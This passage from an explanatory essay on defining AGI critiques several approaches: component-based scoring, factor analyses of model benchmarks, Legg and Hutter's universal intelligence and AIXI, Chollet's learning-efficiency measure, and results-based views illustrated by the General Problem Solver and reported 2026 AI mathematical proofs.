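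Fourati didn't want to choose a single p, so he averaged the results over every p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 got 7% and GPT-5 got 24%. (He used a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure.) He also pointed out that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, since a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of the way to AGI are not on the same scale.

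The formula also requires dividing by zero when a score is zero and p is negative, so Fourati replaced each zero with one millionth. As a result, GPT-5's geometric mean came out as 16% instead of 0. With one billionth it would have been about 8%, so the score depends heavily on a number that has nothing to do with GPT-5's abilities.

A more basic objection is that a score of zero is not always a serious failing. A deaf person would score close to zero on most of the auditory tasks, and a strict average would then rate them as having almost no general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Fourati's argument is much more convincing for memory or reasoning, which nearly every other ability relies on, than for hearing, but a strict average treats all ten components alike.

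The choice of average matters less as a system nears the top score. A total of 95% requires at least half the points in every component, and at 100% all the averages are equal. The choice therefore greatly affects estimates of how far away AGI is, but not the judgment of whether it has arrived.

### Whether the items are separate problems

A list of ten components may describe fewer than ten separate problems if AI models that are good at one component are nearly always good at the others. Researchers have looked into this by taking models' scores on a set of tests and applying the analysis that psychologists use on people's scores.

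Studies of language models have found an even stronger general factor than in people. Krakauer cites Ilić and Gignac, who found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had results on all five of the main ones, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. For those 19, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation.

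Part of this arises because newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, scores for spelling, sprinting and reaching high shelves would correlate strongly among children aged four to fourteen, because older children are better at all three. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. His statistical model, which treats size separately, fitted the data better and better predicted scores on held-out tests.

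The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to the finding that models have become less alike in what they are good at. One factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes this to companies specializing after they had all been building bigger versions of the same thing. This is plausible, but each group had only seven models. A later figure of 64% comes from four models on four benchmarks, and Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor.

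He also suggests that models now give up some abilities to gain others. After subtracting the general factor from the scores, he found that the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated. For example, models that did unusually well on graduate-level science tended to do unusually badly on school arithmetic. But the subtraction produces most of this effect. All five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so each model's remaining scores must sum to roughly zero. Five sets of scores with this constraint will have an average correlation of around −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though which pairs of benchmarks stay positively correlated may still be informative.

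Groups of abilities found in people may not carry over to machines. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models written versions of 13 psychological tasks. It sorted the tasks into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, based on the human research behind them. If the groups carry over, a model's score on one task should be easier to predict from its overall level and its scores on the rest of the group than from its overall level alone. The paper tested this against all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and its grouping was not reliably better than random ones.

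They also found that models make different mistakes from people. The Stroop task is to name the colour of a word and ignore its meaning, which is harder when the word names another colour. This conflict raised people's error rate by 5 percentage points and the models' by 37. Most of the models were small by 2026 standards, and 51 of the 54 answered without reasoning first, so stronger models might behave differently. Hou and colleagues also didn't test the CHC categories. Still, their results are evidence against assuming that the human categories apply to machines.

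None of these studies can show whether AGI needs one breakthrough or several. Factor analysis works on differences between systems, so it can't detect the ability to store memories if every model scores zero on it. The general factor in AI scores therefore mostly reflects abilities that companies already know how to improve. The factor is consistent with Khoja and Hiscott's view that ordinary engineering will raise most of the ten components together, but it gives no reason to expect memory storage to rise with them.

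### Objections to the human yardstick

Giving each component 10% is arbitrary, and the choice of weights has a large effect on the score. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine components shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to 44%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the rest equally, it would rise to 74%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights would be reasonable and that they chose equal ones to reward breadth. This is a fair defence of equal weights for the ten components, but the points within each component are harder to justify. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points, while planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. Adaptation is the part closest to learning an unfamiliar kind of task, yet a system could fail it completely and still score 99%.

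Another complaint is that psychologists designed these tests for people. A short test can stand in for a broad ability in people because those who do well on the test usually have the ability, but this may not hold for machines. A test can also be too easy to be useful. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that eight models all got full marks on the same knowledge test. It also claims as a "theorem" that the general factor in machines has nothing in common with human g, but the theorem is only a list of four supposed causes, with no proof that there are no others.

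Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they test each narrow ability directly, so they rely less on one skill as a proxy for another. That works only if the tasks isolate the abilities, and some don't. Khoja and Hiscott report that on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test made of pictures, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same problems as text. GPT-5 therefore probably lost some of its reasoning points because it couldn't see the puzzle properly.

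Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skill, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". The obvious argument for this is that a paralysed person is no less intelligent. But they don't apply the rule consistently, since they award points for a natural-sounding voice and for drawing circles quickly with a mouse. Burnell and colleagues count controlling a body or a robot as part of generation. A forecaster needs to know which rule applies, because a system could reach 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' older definition without being able to do physical tasks such as making a sandwich.

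The last dispute is about whether human level is the right bar, and which humans set it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human" doesn't specify which people, tasks or conditions. A reader of Todd's post made a similar point about tools, noting that a mathematician can do far more with a pencil than without one. Todd objects to comparisons with randomly chosen people because employers hire specialists.

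Even a precise bar can be misleading. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the people in their sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but people's abilities are uneven too. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only about 1 person in 11 is above the median on all ten, and about 1 in 11 is below it on all ten. A system just above the median on every faculty would be more evenly capable than most people, yet about ten people in eleven would beat it on at least one. The 100% mark in *A Definition of AGI* is higher still. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered every area tested, which is more than a college degree requires.

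The best defence of requiring human-level ability is practical. Todd argues that an AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool, while one that can do almost everything people do could act independently and add to the workforce. This is a good reason to care about the whole range of abilities, but a weaker reason to require human level in each, since a company deciding whether to replace an accountant would not care whether the system could repeat a rhythm.

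## The view that general intelligence is one problem, not a list

Scoring progress toward AGI with a list requires choosing the items and deciding how much each one counts. Some theorists avoid both choices by defining general intelligence as a single quantity. Planning, memory and pattern recognition then matter only as far as they raise that quantity, and nobody has to check them off separately. Theorists disagree about what the quantity should be. One well-known definition uses how well a system performs across every environment that a computer could simulate, while another uses how efficiently a system learns.

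### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed dozens of experts' definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of the phrase mathematically.

An agent here is anything that acts, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. At each turn, the agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Rewards take the place of instructions, as in dog training, so the set-up also covers agents that don't understand language. In one example, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins turn out to be biased, a good player notices and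 changes the guess.

To get a single score, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally, and the simpler ones count for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them.
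- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because the program has to contain nearly the whole string.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description.

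The weights build in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also rely on it. A test-taker asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because it could only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it would get some reward in many simple environments. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how well a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialized for information from human senses, so some learning programs might come close to people or even beat them.

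### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

To score well on this measure, an agent has to predict what its environment will do. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal method of prediction. To continue a series of 0s and 1s, Solomonoff induction uses every program that would have printed the digits so far. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, predicts the next digit by weighted vote, and then discards the programs that got it wrong. If a fairly short program generates the series, it starts with a large share of the vote, and its share grows as other programs are discarded. The total number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates the series.

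Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, concluded that sequence prediction "has been solved in a universal way", if one ignores the cost of computing. But a predictor only watches. AIXI, an agent that Hutter had introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, also acts. It treats every program q as a possible environment. At each turn it goes through four steps:

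1. It keeps only the programs that would have produced all its observations and rewards so far, given the actions it took.
2. It gives each remaining program the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits.
3. For every possible plan p, including how to respond to whatever happens, it works out the future reward V(p, q) in each of these environments.
4. It finds the plan with the highest weighted total, Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q), and takes the first action in that plan.

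AIXI starts its calculation again after each observation. No agent can have a higher universal intelligence than AIXI, because AIXI maximizes the same weighted sum that defines universal intelligence. It has no separate parts for learning, planning or recognizing patterns. Hutter described how prediction, strategy games, finding the minimum of a function and learning from labelled examples could all be special cases of the one problem AIXI solves.

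Hutter called AIXI a formal solution to the problem of AI. To the objection that this claim is empty because unlimited computing power makes many problems easy, he replied that such power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because nobody had stated precisely what those problems were. He proposed AIXI as a way to state them.

### What AIXI leaves unsolved

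Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute K. To be sure of having found the shortest program for something, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Hutter therefore designed a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps per turn. It is at least as intelligent, by a ranking he defined, as any other agent within the same limits. But its computing time is proportional to t × 2^l. Any useful learning program would be far longer than 400 bits, or about 50 characters of text, yet even that limit leaves some 10¹²⁰ programs to consider, as many as Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games.

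Like the agent, the measure cannot be computed exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical test based on the measure. An evaluator can test an agent in environments made from random programs and weight the results by program length, but a finite sample gives only an estimate.

A more serious problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on the reference machine that runs it. For prediction, the choice of machine matters little. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translator program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator and adds only a limited number of errors. Legg and Hutter knew that switching could also change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to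 be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no similar protection. They constructed a reference machine that gives a very high weight to a trap environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed rule, such as "always do nothing". If the agent ever breaks the rule, it never gets any reward again. While the agent obeys, its observations fit the trap and a normal world equally well, so it never learns that breaking the rule would be safe.

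For example, suppose AIXI gives the trap a 99% probability, and obeying the rule is worth 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Disobeying has an expected value of only about 0.01, even if it would earn the maximum reward in a normal world, so AIXI obeys forever. If the task were to predict 0s and 1s and the rule got only every third digit right, AIXI would still follow it and do worse than random guessing.

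Other reference machines cause different failures. One makes every action look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another that stops AIXItl from acting.

Leike and Hutter also showed that the score depends on the reference machine. For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some machine gives it almost the highest possible score. Two other arguments for AIXI are also weak. Legg and Hutter had cited a proof that AIXI comes to perform optimally wherever a general agent could, but the proof doesn't apply to the full set of computable environments. Hutter had proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere, but the same is true of every agent, because some environment always rewards that agent's choices and punishes the alternatives.

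A defender can rightly object that these reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring that the machine can imitate an ordinary one with little added program length isn't enough, since the machine with the 99% trap can run any ordinary program with about seven extra bits.

Exploring more would make AIXI less dependent on a bad starting assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible environment at random, weighted by how probable each now seems, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. But exploration can be fatal. Hutter gave the example of two worlds in which the agent's first action sends it permanently to heaven or hell, and the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other, so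 no agent can do well in both. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that explores enough to overcome any starting assumption has to take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

AIXI is therefore a weaker solution in principle than Shannon's procedure for perfect chess, which has no free choices and is provably correct. AIXI solves the problem of general intelligence only after someone has picked a reference machine, and a bad pick can ruin it. Sequence prediction has a better claim to be solved in principle, because changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of errors.

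AIXI precisely states one problem that includes prediction, learning and planning, and it gives real systems an ideal to approximate. It doesn't show how to build such a system, so its existence gives forecasters no reason to expect AGI sooner. AIXI doesn't need hierarchical planning, because it checks every plan in full, or a strategy for what to remember, because it uses its whole history at each turn. A real system can't do either, so many of the problems on the lists come back as soon as computing power is limited.

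### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics think universal intelligence is impossible even in theory. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. According to the theorem, all methods of searching for the best answer do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Similarly, if every series of 0s and 1s is equally likely, the next digit is 0 half the time, whatever came before, so no method of prediction can beat guessing.

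Legg and Hutter have a good reply to the claim that no learner can be better than another in general. They don't count all environments equally, and real environments aren't a uniform random sample either. For example, yesterday's temperature helps predict today's, and the start of a sentence helps predict the end.

But even on this reply, a learner does well only if its assumptions suit the world it is in, and not everyone accepts simplicity as the right assumption. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The trap illustrates the difficulty, since a rigged reference machine can make a bizarre world count as simple.

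### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) accepts that our universe isn't a random sample of possible problems, but draws a different conclusion from the theorem. If every learner needs assumptions that suit its tasks, then no intelligence is general in an absolute sense. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but worse than a very simple mechanical rule at finding the longest. Chollet therefore rejects the single absolute scale of universal intelligence. He considers human intelligence general only across the range of tasks people can learn, and AGI would be a system that matches it over that range.

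He also thinks AI researchers have made the mistake of mostly testing skill. Developers can increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent, by building in knowledge of the task or supplying a lot of training data. In the extreme case, a program could store millions of situations with a good action for each, and respond to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. It would hardly generalize at all, but with enough data it could master any video game.

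OpenAI Five, a system that played the game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within a few days.

We tend to judge machines by what a skill would mean in a person. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so someone who plays well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things too. Deep Blue's skill came mostly from the intelligence of the engineers who built it. Chollet uses this difference to explain why people so often stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. They had assumed that chess requires general intelligence, and they were right to drop that assumption when a program without general intelligence played well.

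So no single task can prove a system intelligent, unless the task is to learn a wide range of new tasks. This removes most items from the lists. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues give reading and writing a tenth of their AGI score, but Chollet would leave both out of a test of general intelligence, because people learn them through experience and a system that learned efficiently would learn them anyway.

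Chollet distinguishes four degrees of generalization:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | only cases that leave nothing uncertain | a tic-tac-toe program that checks every possible game |
| Local | new cases of a familiar task | a program that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs |
| Broad | unforeseen situations across related tasks | a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
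| Extreme | new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | people |

In 2019 he thought that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not got beyond local generalization.

Chollet also requires that a test task be new to the developers as well as to the system. In the 1960s, for example, Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in IQ tests. The program hadn't seen the particular questions, but Evans knew what such questions were like and wrote a method for answering them. New levels of a known game don't meet this requirement, since developers can often generate as many practice levels as they want.

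### Chollet's formula

In words, Chollet defines intelligence as skill times generalization, divided by priors plus experience. Priors are whatever relevant knowledge the system starts with. In symbols,

I = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ], summed over C

- T ranges over the chosen scope, such as all the tasks that people can learn.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving T, and ω is how much one values reaching it.
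- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice after which the system reaches that level, and Pr(C) is its probability.
- P, for priors, is the share of the shortest good solution that the system contains at the start.
- E, for experience, is the share that the system gets from new and relevant information during practice. A slow learner may need the same information several times, and each time counts.
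- GD is generalization difficulty. Take the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice, and add what the system knew at the start. GD is the share of the solution that is still missing.

The shares are ratios of Kolmogorov complexities. For example, suppose the shortest good solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and three systems learn to solve it equally well. System A starts with 200 relevant bits and picks up the other 800 the first time they appear, so its priors are 0.2 and its experience is 0.8. If generalization difficulty is 0.6, its score on this task, leaving out ω and θ, is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. System B starts with the same 200 bits but needs so much repetition that its experience is 3.8, so its score is 0.6 / (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.15. System C starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits. It has at most 100 bits left to work out, so neither its generalization difficulty nor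 its score can exceed 0.1.

Simplicity plays a different role in Chollet's account than in universal intelligence. If the simplest rule that fits the practice cases also works on the test, generalization difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit. He illustrates the reason with an example in which the simplest rule fails. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", so the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. If the next case is −0.1 and the answer is "true", that rule gets it wrong, but a program that copies the answer from the nearest stored number gets it right.

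The example shows that the simplest rule can fail, but not that it usually does. If the answer for −0.1 had been "false", the simplest rule would have been right and the other program wrong. The example is also a weak objection to Solomonoff induction, which keeps every rule that fits the data, not only the simplest.

### Measuring what a system already knows

The formula is hard to apply to a model trained on much of the internet. Nobody can compute the complexities exactly, and Chollet admits that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and says systems with more built-in knowledge than a test assumes shouldn't take it. A strict reading of that rule would exclude every large language model.

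In the formula itself, knowledge unrelated to the task barely affects P, so a model doesn't lose points on a grid puzzle for knowing thousands of recipes. But an evaluator still has to find out what relevant knowledge the model has. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the latest test based on the theory, gives an example from an earlier test. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as a grid of numbers and correctly worked out which colour each number stood for without being told the code. It had evidently seen a lot of material about these puzzles in training.

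It isn't clear what counts as the learner. The internet text is experience if the learner is the company's whole training process, but it is part of the priors if the learner is the finished model, which can learn further from what it sees during a task. The text counts against the system either way, because the formula adds priors and experience together.

In practice, *ARC-AGI-3* replaces the denominator with a count of the moves a player makes in an unfamiliar game. This count leaves out training and any reasoning between moves. A developer could therefore still get a good score through preparation, and the test relies on its games being new to prevent that.

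### Whether efficiency matters if the result is good

Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table of stored answers, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Such a table could do extremely well on their measure. Leike and Hutter proved that an agent can get as close as one likes to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for enough of the early turns, if rewards in the distant future count for little. The same table would score almost nothing by Chollet's formula.

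Legg and Hutter defend their position by imagining a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. We wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. That is a fair point about computing resources, but Chollet's main formula leaves those out too. Universal intelligence also rewards fast learning, since a slow learner collects less reward. The two measures differ mainly in how they treat built-in knowledge, which earns full credit under universal intelligence but lowers the score under Chollet's measure.

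Chollet's position oddly implies that a machine that could do every human task from the day it was switched on would have zero intelligence, because it would have nothing left to generalize. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the theory, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Chollet doesn't insist that it does. He offers his definition as a useful guide for research, and he agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when someone only wants a particular task done.

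If most jobs change slowly, companies could train systems for one job after another and automate a large part of the economy without building a system that learns efficiently. This strategy fails where new tasks appear faster than developers can prepare for them. Chollet's measure of learning efficiency is therefore more useful for forecasting how well a system will handle work that nobody prepared it for than how much existing work it can take over.

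### Whether people are a fair baseline

Chollet wants tests that require only what people know from birth, so that people and machines can be compared on equal terms. He takes his list of this knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology which holds that people are born with basic expectations about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and shapes and space. For example, they expect an object to continue existing when it is out of sight. A test based on these expectations wouldn't use language, arrows or pictures of cats.

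The argument for this baseline is that every learner needs some assumptions, and a comparison is unfair if one side starts with much better ones. But psychologists haven't settled what people know at birth, as Chollet acknowledges. A machine that learns quickly could also fail such a test because it lacks the assumptions people start with.

The baseline is also less fair than it looks. Evolution gave people ways of learning as well as knowledge about objects and space. Chollet counts the knowledge as priors, but he regards the ways of learning as part of the intelligence that the test is meant to measure. A language model gets both from its training text. Irie and Lake argue that ordinary web pages give models accidental practice at learning new words. To treat the model like a person, an evaluator would have to count its knowledge as priors and its ways of learning as intelligence. Nobody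 knows how to separate the two in a model, and Chollet says the line between them is subjective even in people.

His best answer is that the evaluator doesn't need to separate them if the task is so unfamiliar that neither stored facts nor rehearsed methods will help. But then the evaluator has to know that the task is unfamiliar, which is hard to establish for a model whose training data few outsiders have seen.

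## The view that results settle it: general problem solving from 1959 to 2026

Chollet gives a system no credit for a skill that its developers built in. Many people in the AI industry think that only the skill matters. They consider a problem solved once systems do the things that people thought required solving it, regardless of how the systems came to do them or who listed the problem. Once machines translate novels well, for example, it no longer matters in practice whether translation was AI-complete.

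Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has held a version of this view since 2017. In Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that clever techniques don't matter much, and neither do claims that "we need a new method to do something". He thinks progress depends on seven things: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at large scale, and two technical factors that keep the calculations stable.

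His evidence is that abilities have appeared without anyone solving them separately. Around the time of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, he saw a model continue the pattern in a list of house prices and floor areas. It was doing rough linear regression, the statistical method of fitting a line to data, though it had not been trained on that exact task. Researchers also used to treat reasoning as a separate problem from language. Companies then trained language models on contest mathematics, and scores rose by a similar amount each time the length of training doubled.

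Chen, Belkin and colleagues went further in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature*, and answered yes. They concluded that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems that are generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They also criticized sceptics who name a new barrier whenever AI crosses the last one, calling "hypotheses that retreat before each new success" a dogma and not a scientific theory (quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, 2026). The complaint is fair against anyone who, like Bouchard, lists unsolved problems without saying what would count as solving them.

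Some retreat is reasonable, though, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei, argued in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, Patel (2025) wrote, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that his old idea of what such work requires was too narrow. He now defines AGI as a system that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. That definition is also based on results, but harder ones than Chen and colleagues require. Patel and Amodei therefore disagree more about which results settle the question than about whether results can settle it.

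Some claims in this debate don't depend on any particular result. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that this is a claim about how people will look back on the moment, not a report that Astra passed a test. Brockman also described AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept, and it is hard to think of a test result that would prove him wrong.

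Chen and colleagues' claim is easier to dispute. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to them, objects that benchmarks measure specific abilities under controlled conditions. General problem solving is a good test of the view that results settle the question, because some of the evidence no longer comes from benchmarks. It is also one of the oldest entries on any list of sub-problems, and researchers once named a program after it.

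### The General Problem Solver

In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Two years later, Simon, Newell and Cliff Shaw presented a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS.

GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked the most serious difference, and searched for an action that would remove it. If something blocked that action, removing the obstacle became a new goal, which the program handled in the same way. For each kind of task, a person had to describe the possible situations, the allowed actions, the differences that could arise, which actions affected which differences, and which differences were most serious.

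The Tower of Hanoi illustrates this well. Three disks, small, medium and large, sit in a pile on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to peg C, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Suppose the program treats a misplaced larger disk as a more serious difference than a misplaced smaller one.

1. The most serious difference is that the large disk is on A. Moving it to C would fix that, but the other two disks are on top of it. They can't go to C, which has to be empty, so they must go to B.
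2. The new goal is to move the medium disk to B. The small disk is on top of it and has to be out of the way of both A and B, so it goes to C. The medium disk then goes to B.
3. The program returns to the large disk. The small disk is now blocking C, so it goes to B, on top of the medium one. The large disk moves to C.
4. The most serious remaining difference is the medium disk on B. The small disk moves off it to A, and the medium disk goes to C.
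5. Only the small disk is out of place, and it moves to C.

That takes seven moves, the fewest possible, and the program never has to backtrack. It uses each obstacle to decide what to do next, unlike Shannon's procedure for perfect chess, which lists every line of play.

The method works less well when a solution requires a move that seems to lead away from the goal. In another classic puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Halfway through, two people have to go back to the side they started from. A program that looks for moves that reduce the difference between the current state and the goal will tend to pass over this move.

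In a 1969 book about GPS, George Ernst and Newell reported that a later version had handled eleven kinds of task, including both of these puzzles, simple integrals, logic proofs, parsing sentences, and continuing a series of letters. The range was impressive for one program, but the problems were small. The inventors had called GPS "general" because the part that solved problems contained no facts about any particular task. To most readers the name suggested a machine that could solve problems in general, but GPS couldn't start on a problem until someone had described it in the right form.

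The AI researcher Drew McDermott used GPS as an example in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, which warned against "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming parts of a program after the abilities one hopes they have. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND may later read the code and believe that the routine understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. By then, he wrote, GPS meant "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles", and its original name had caused needless excitement. He thought the program should have been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

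McDermott's advice to give programs dull names, such as G0034, is still useful, since "Welcome to the G0034 era" would not have made headlines. But it also helps people who judge by results, because some achievements, such as proving a famous theorem, are just as impressive when the program has a dull name.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula estimates that number to within about 1.1 million. It implies a similar limit on the error however far one counts.

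The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which every step of an argument is explicit enough for a computer to check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) The communities had checked that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and that several independently written proof checkers accept every step. Because of these checks, nobody has to read the 17 million lines to be sure of the result.

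Experts had expected this problem to be exceptionally hard. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Tao later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The hypothesis was one of the Millennium problems, each of which carried a $1 million prize. OpenAI had solved another in September, and skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve one more by the end of the year.

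So by the standard of results, AI systems can now help do what a leading mathematician thought would take new mathematics. Someone could still reply, as Chollet did about chess, that proving the Riemann hypothesis turned out not to require general intelligence. That may be so, but unlike Deep Blue, the Claude models can also write programs, answer legal questions and hold conversations, among other things. Williams raises a better doubt, that a system might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

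### Hundreds of other problems

One famous theorem might be a lucky case, but on 6 October, six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI had released solutions to 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took about three hours of the computing a ChatGPT Pro subscriber might use, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

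One of the solutions is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for a whole family of optimization problems, beating a standard approximation method even slightly is as hard as solving an NP-complete problem. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had spent much of her career trying to prove the conjecture, found the paper horribly written. She also said that the proof invents a completely new code, built by a strange recursive construction, which she called "alien craziness". The mathematician Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that two of the solutions use a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, although the two problems "could not be farther apart".

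A company chooses what to announce, so its successes don't show how much of mathematics has changed. Counting how many problems have been solved from a list that already existed is fairer. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked at five of these lists, including the Millennium problems, and called such counts a crude metric. It found that mathematics had probably sped up but that the change was hard to measure.

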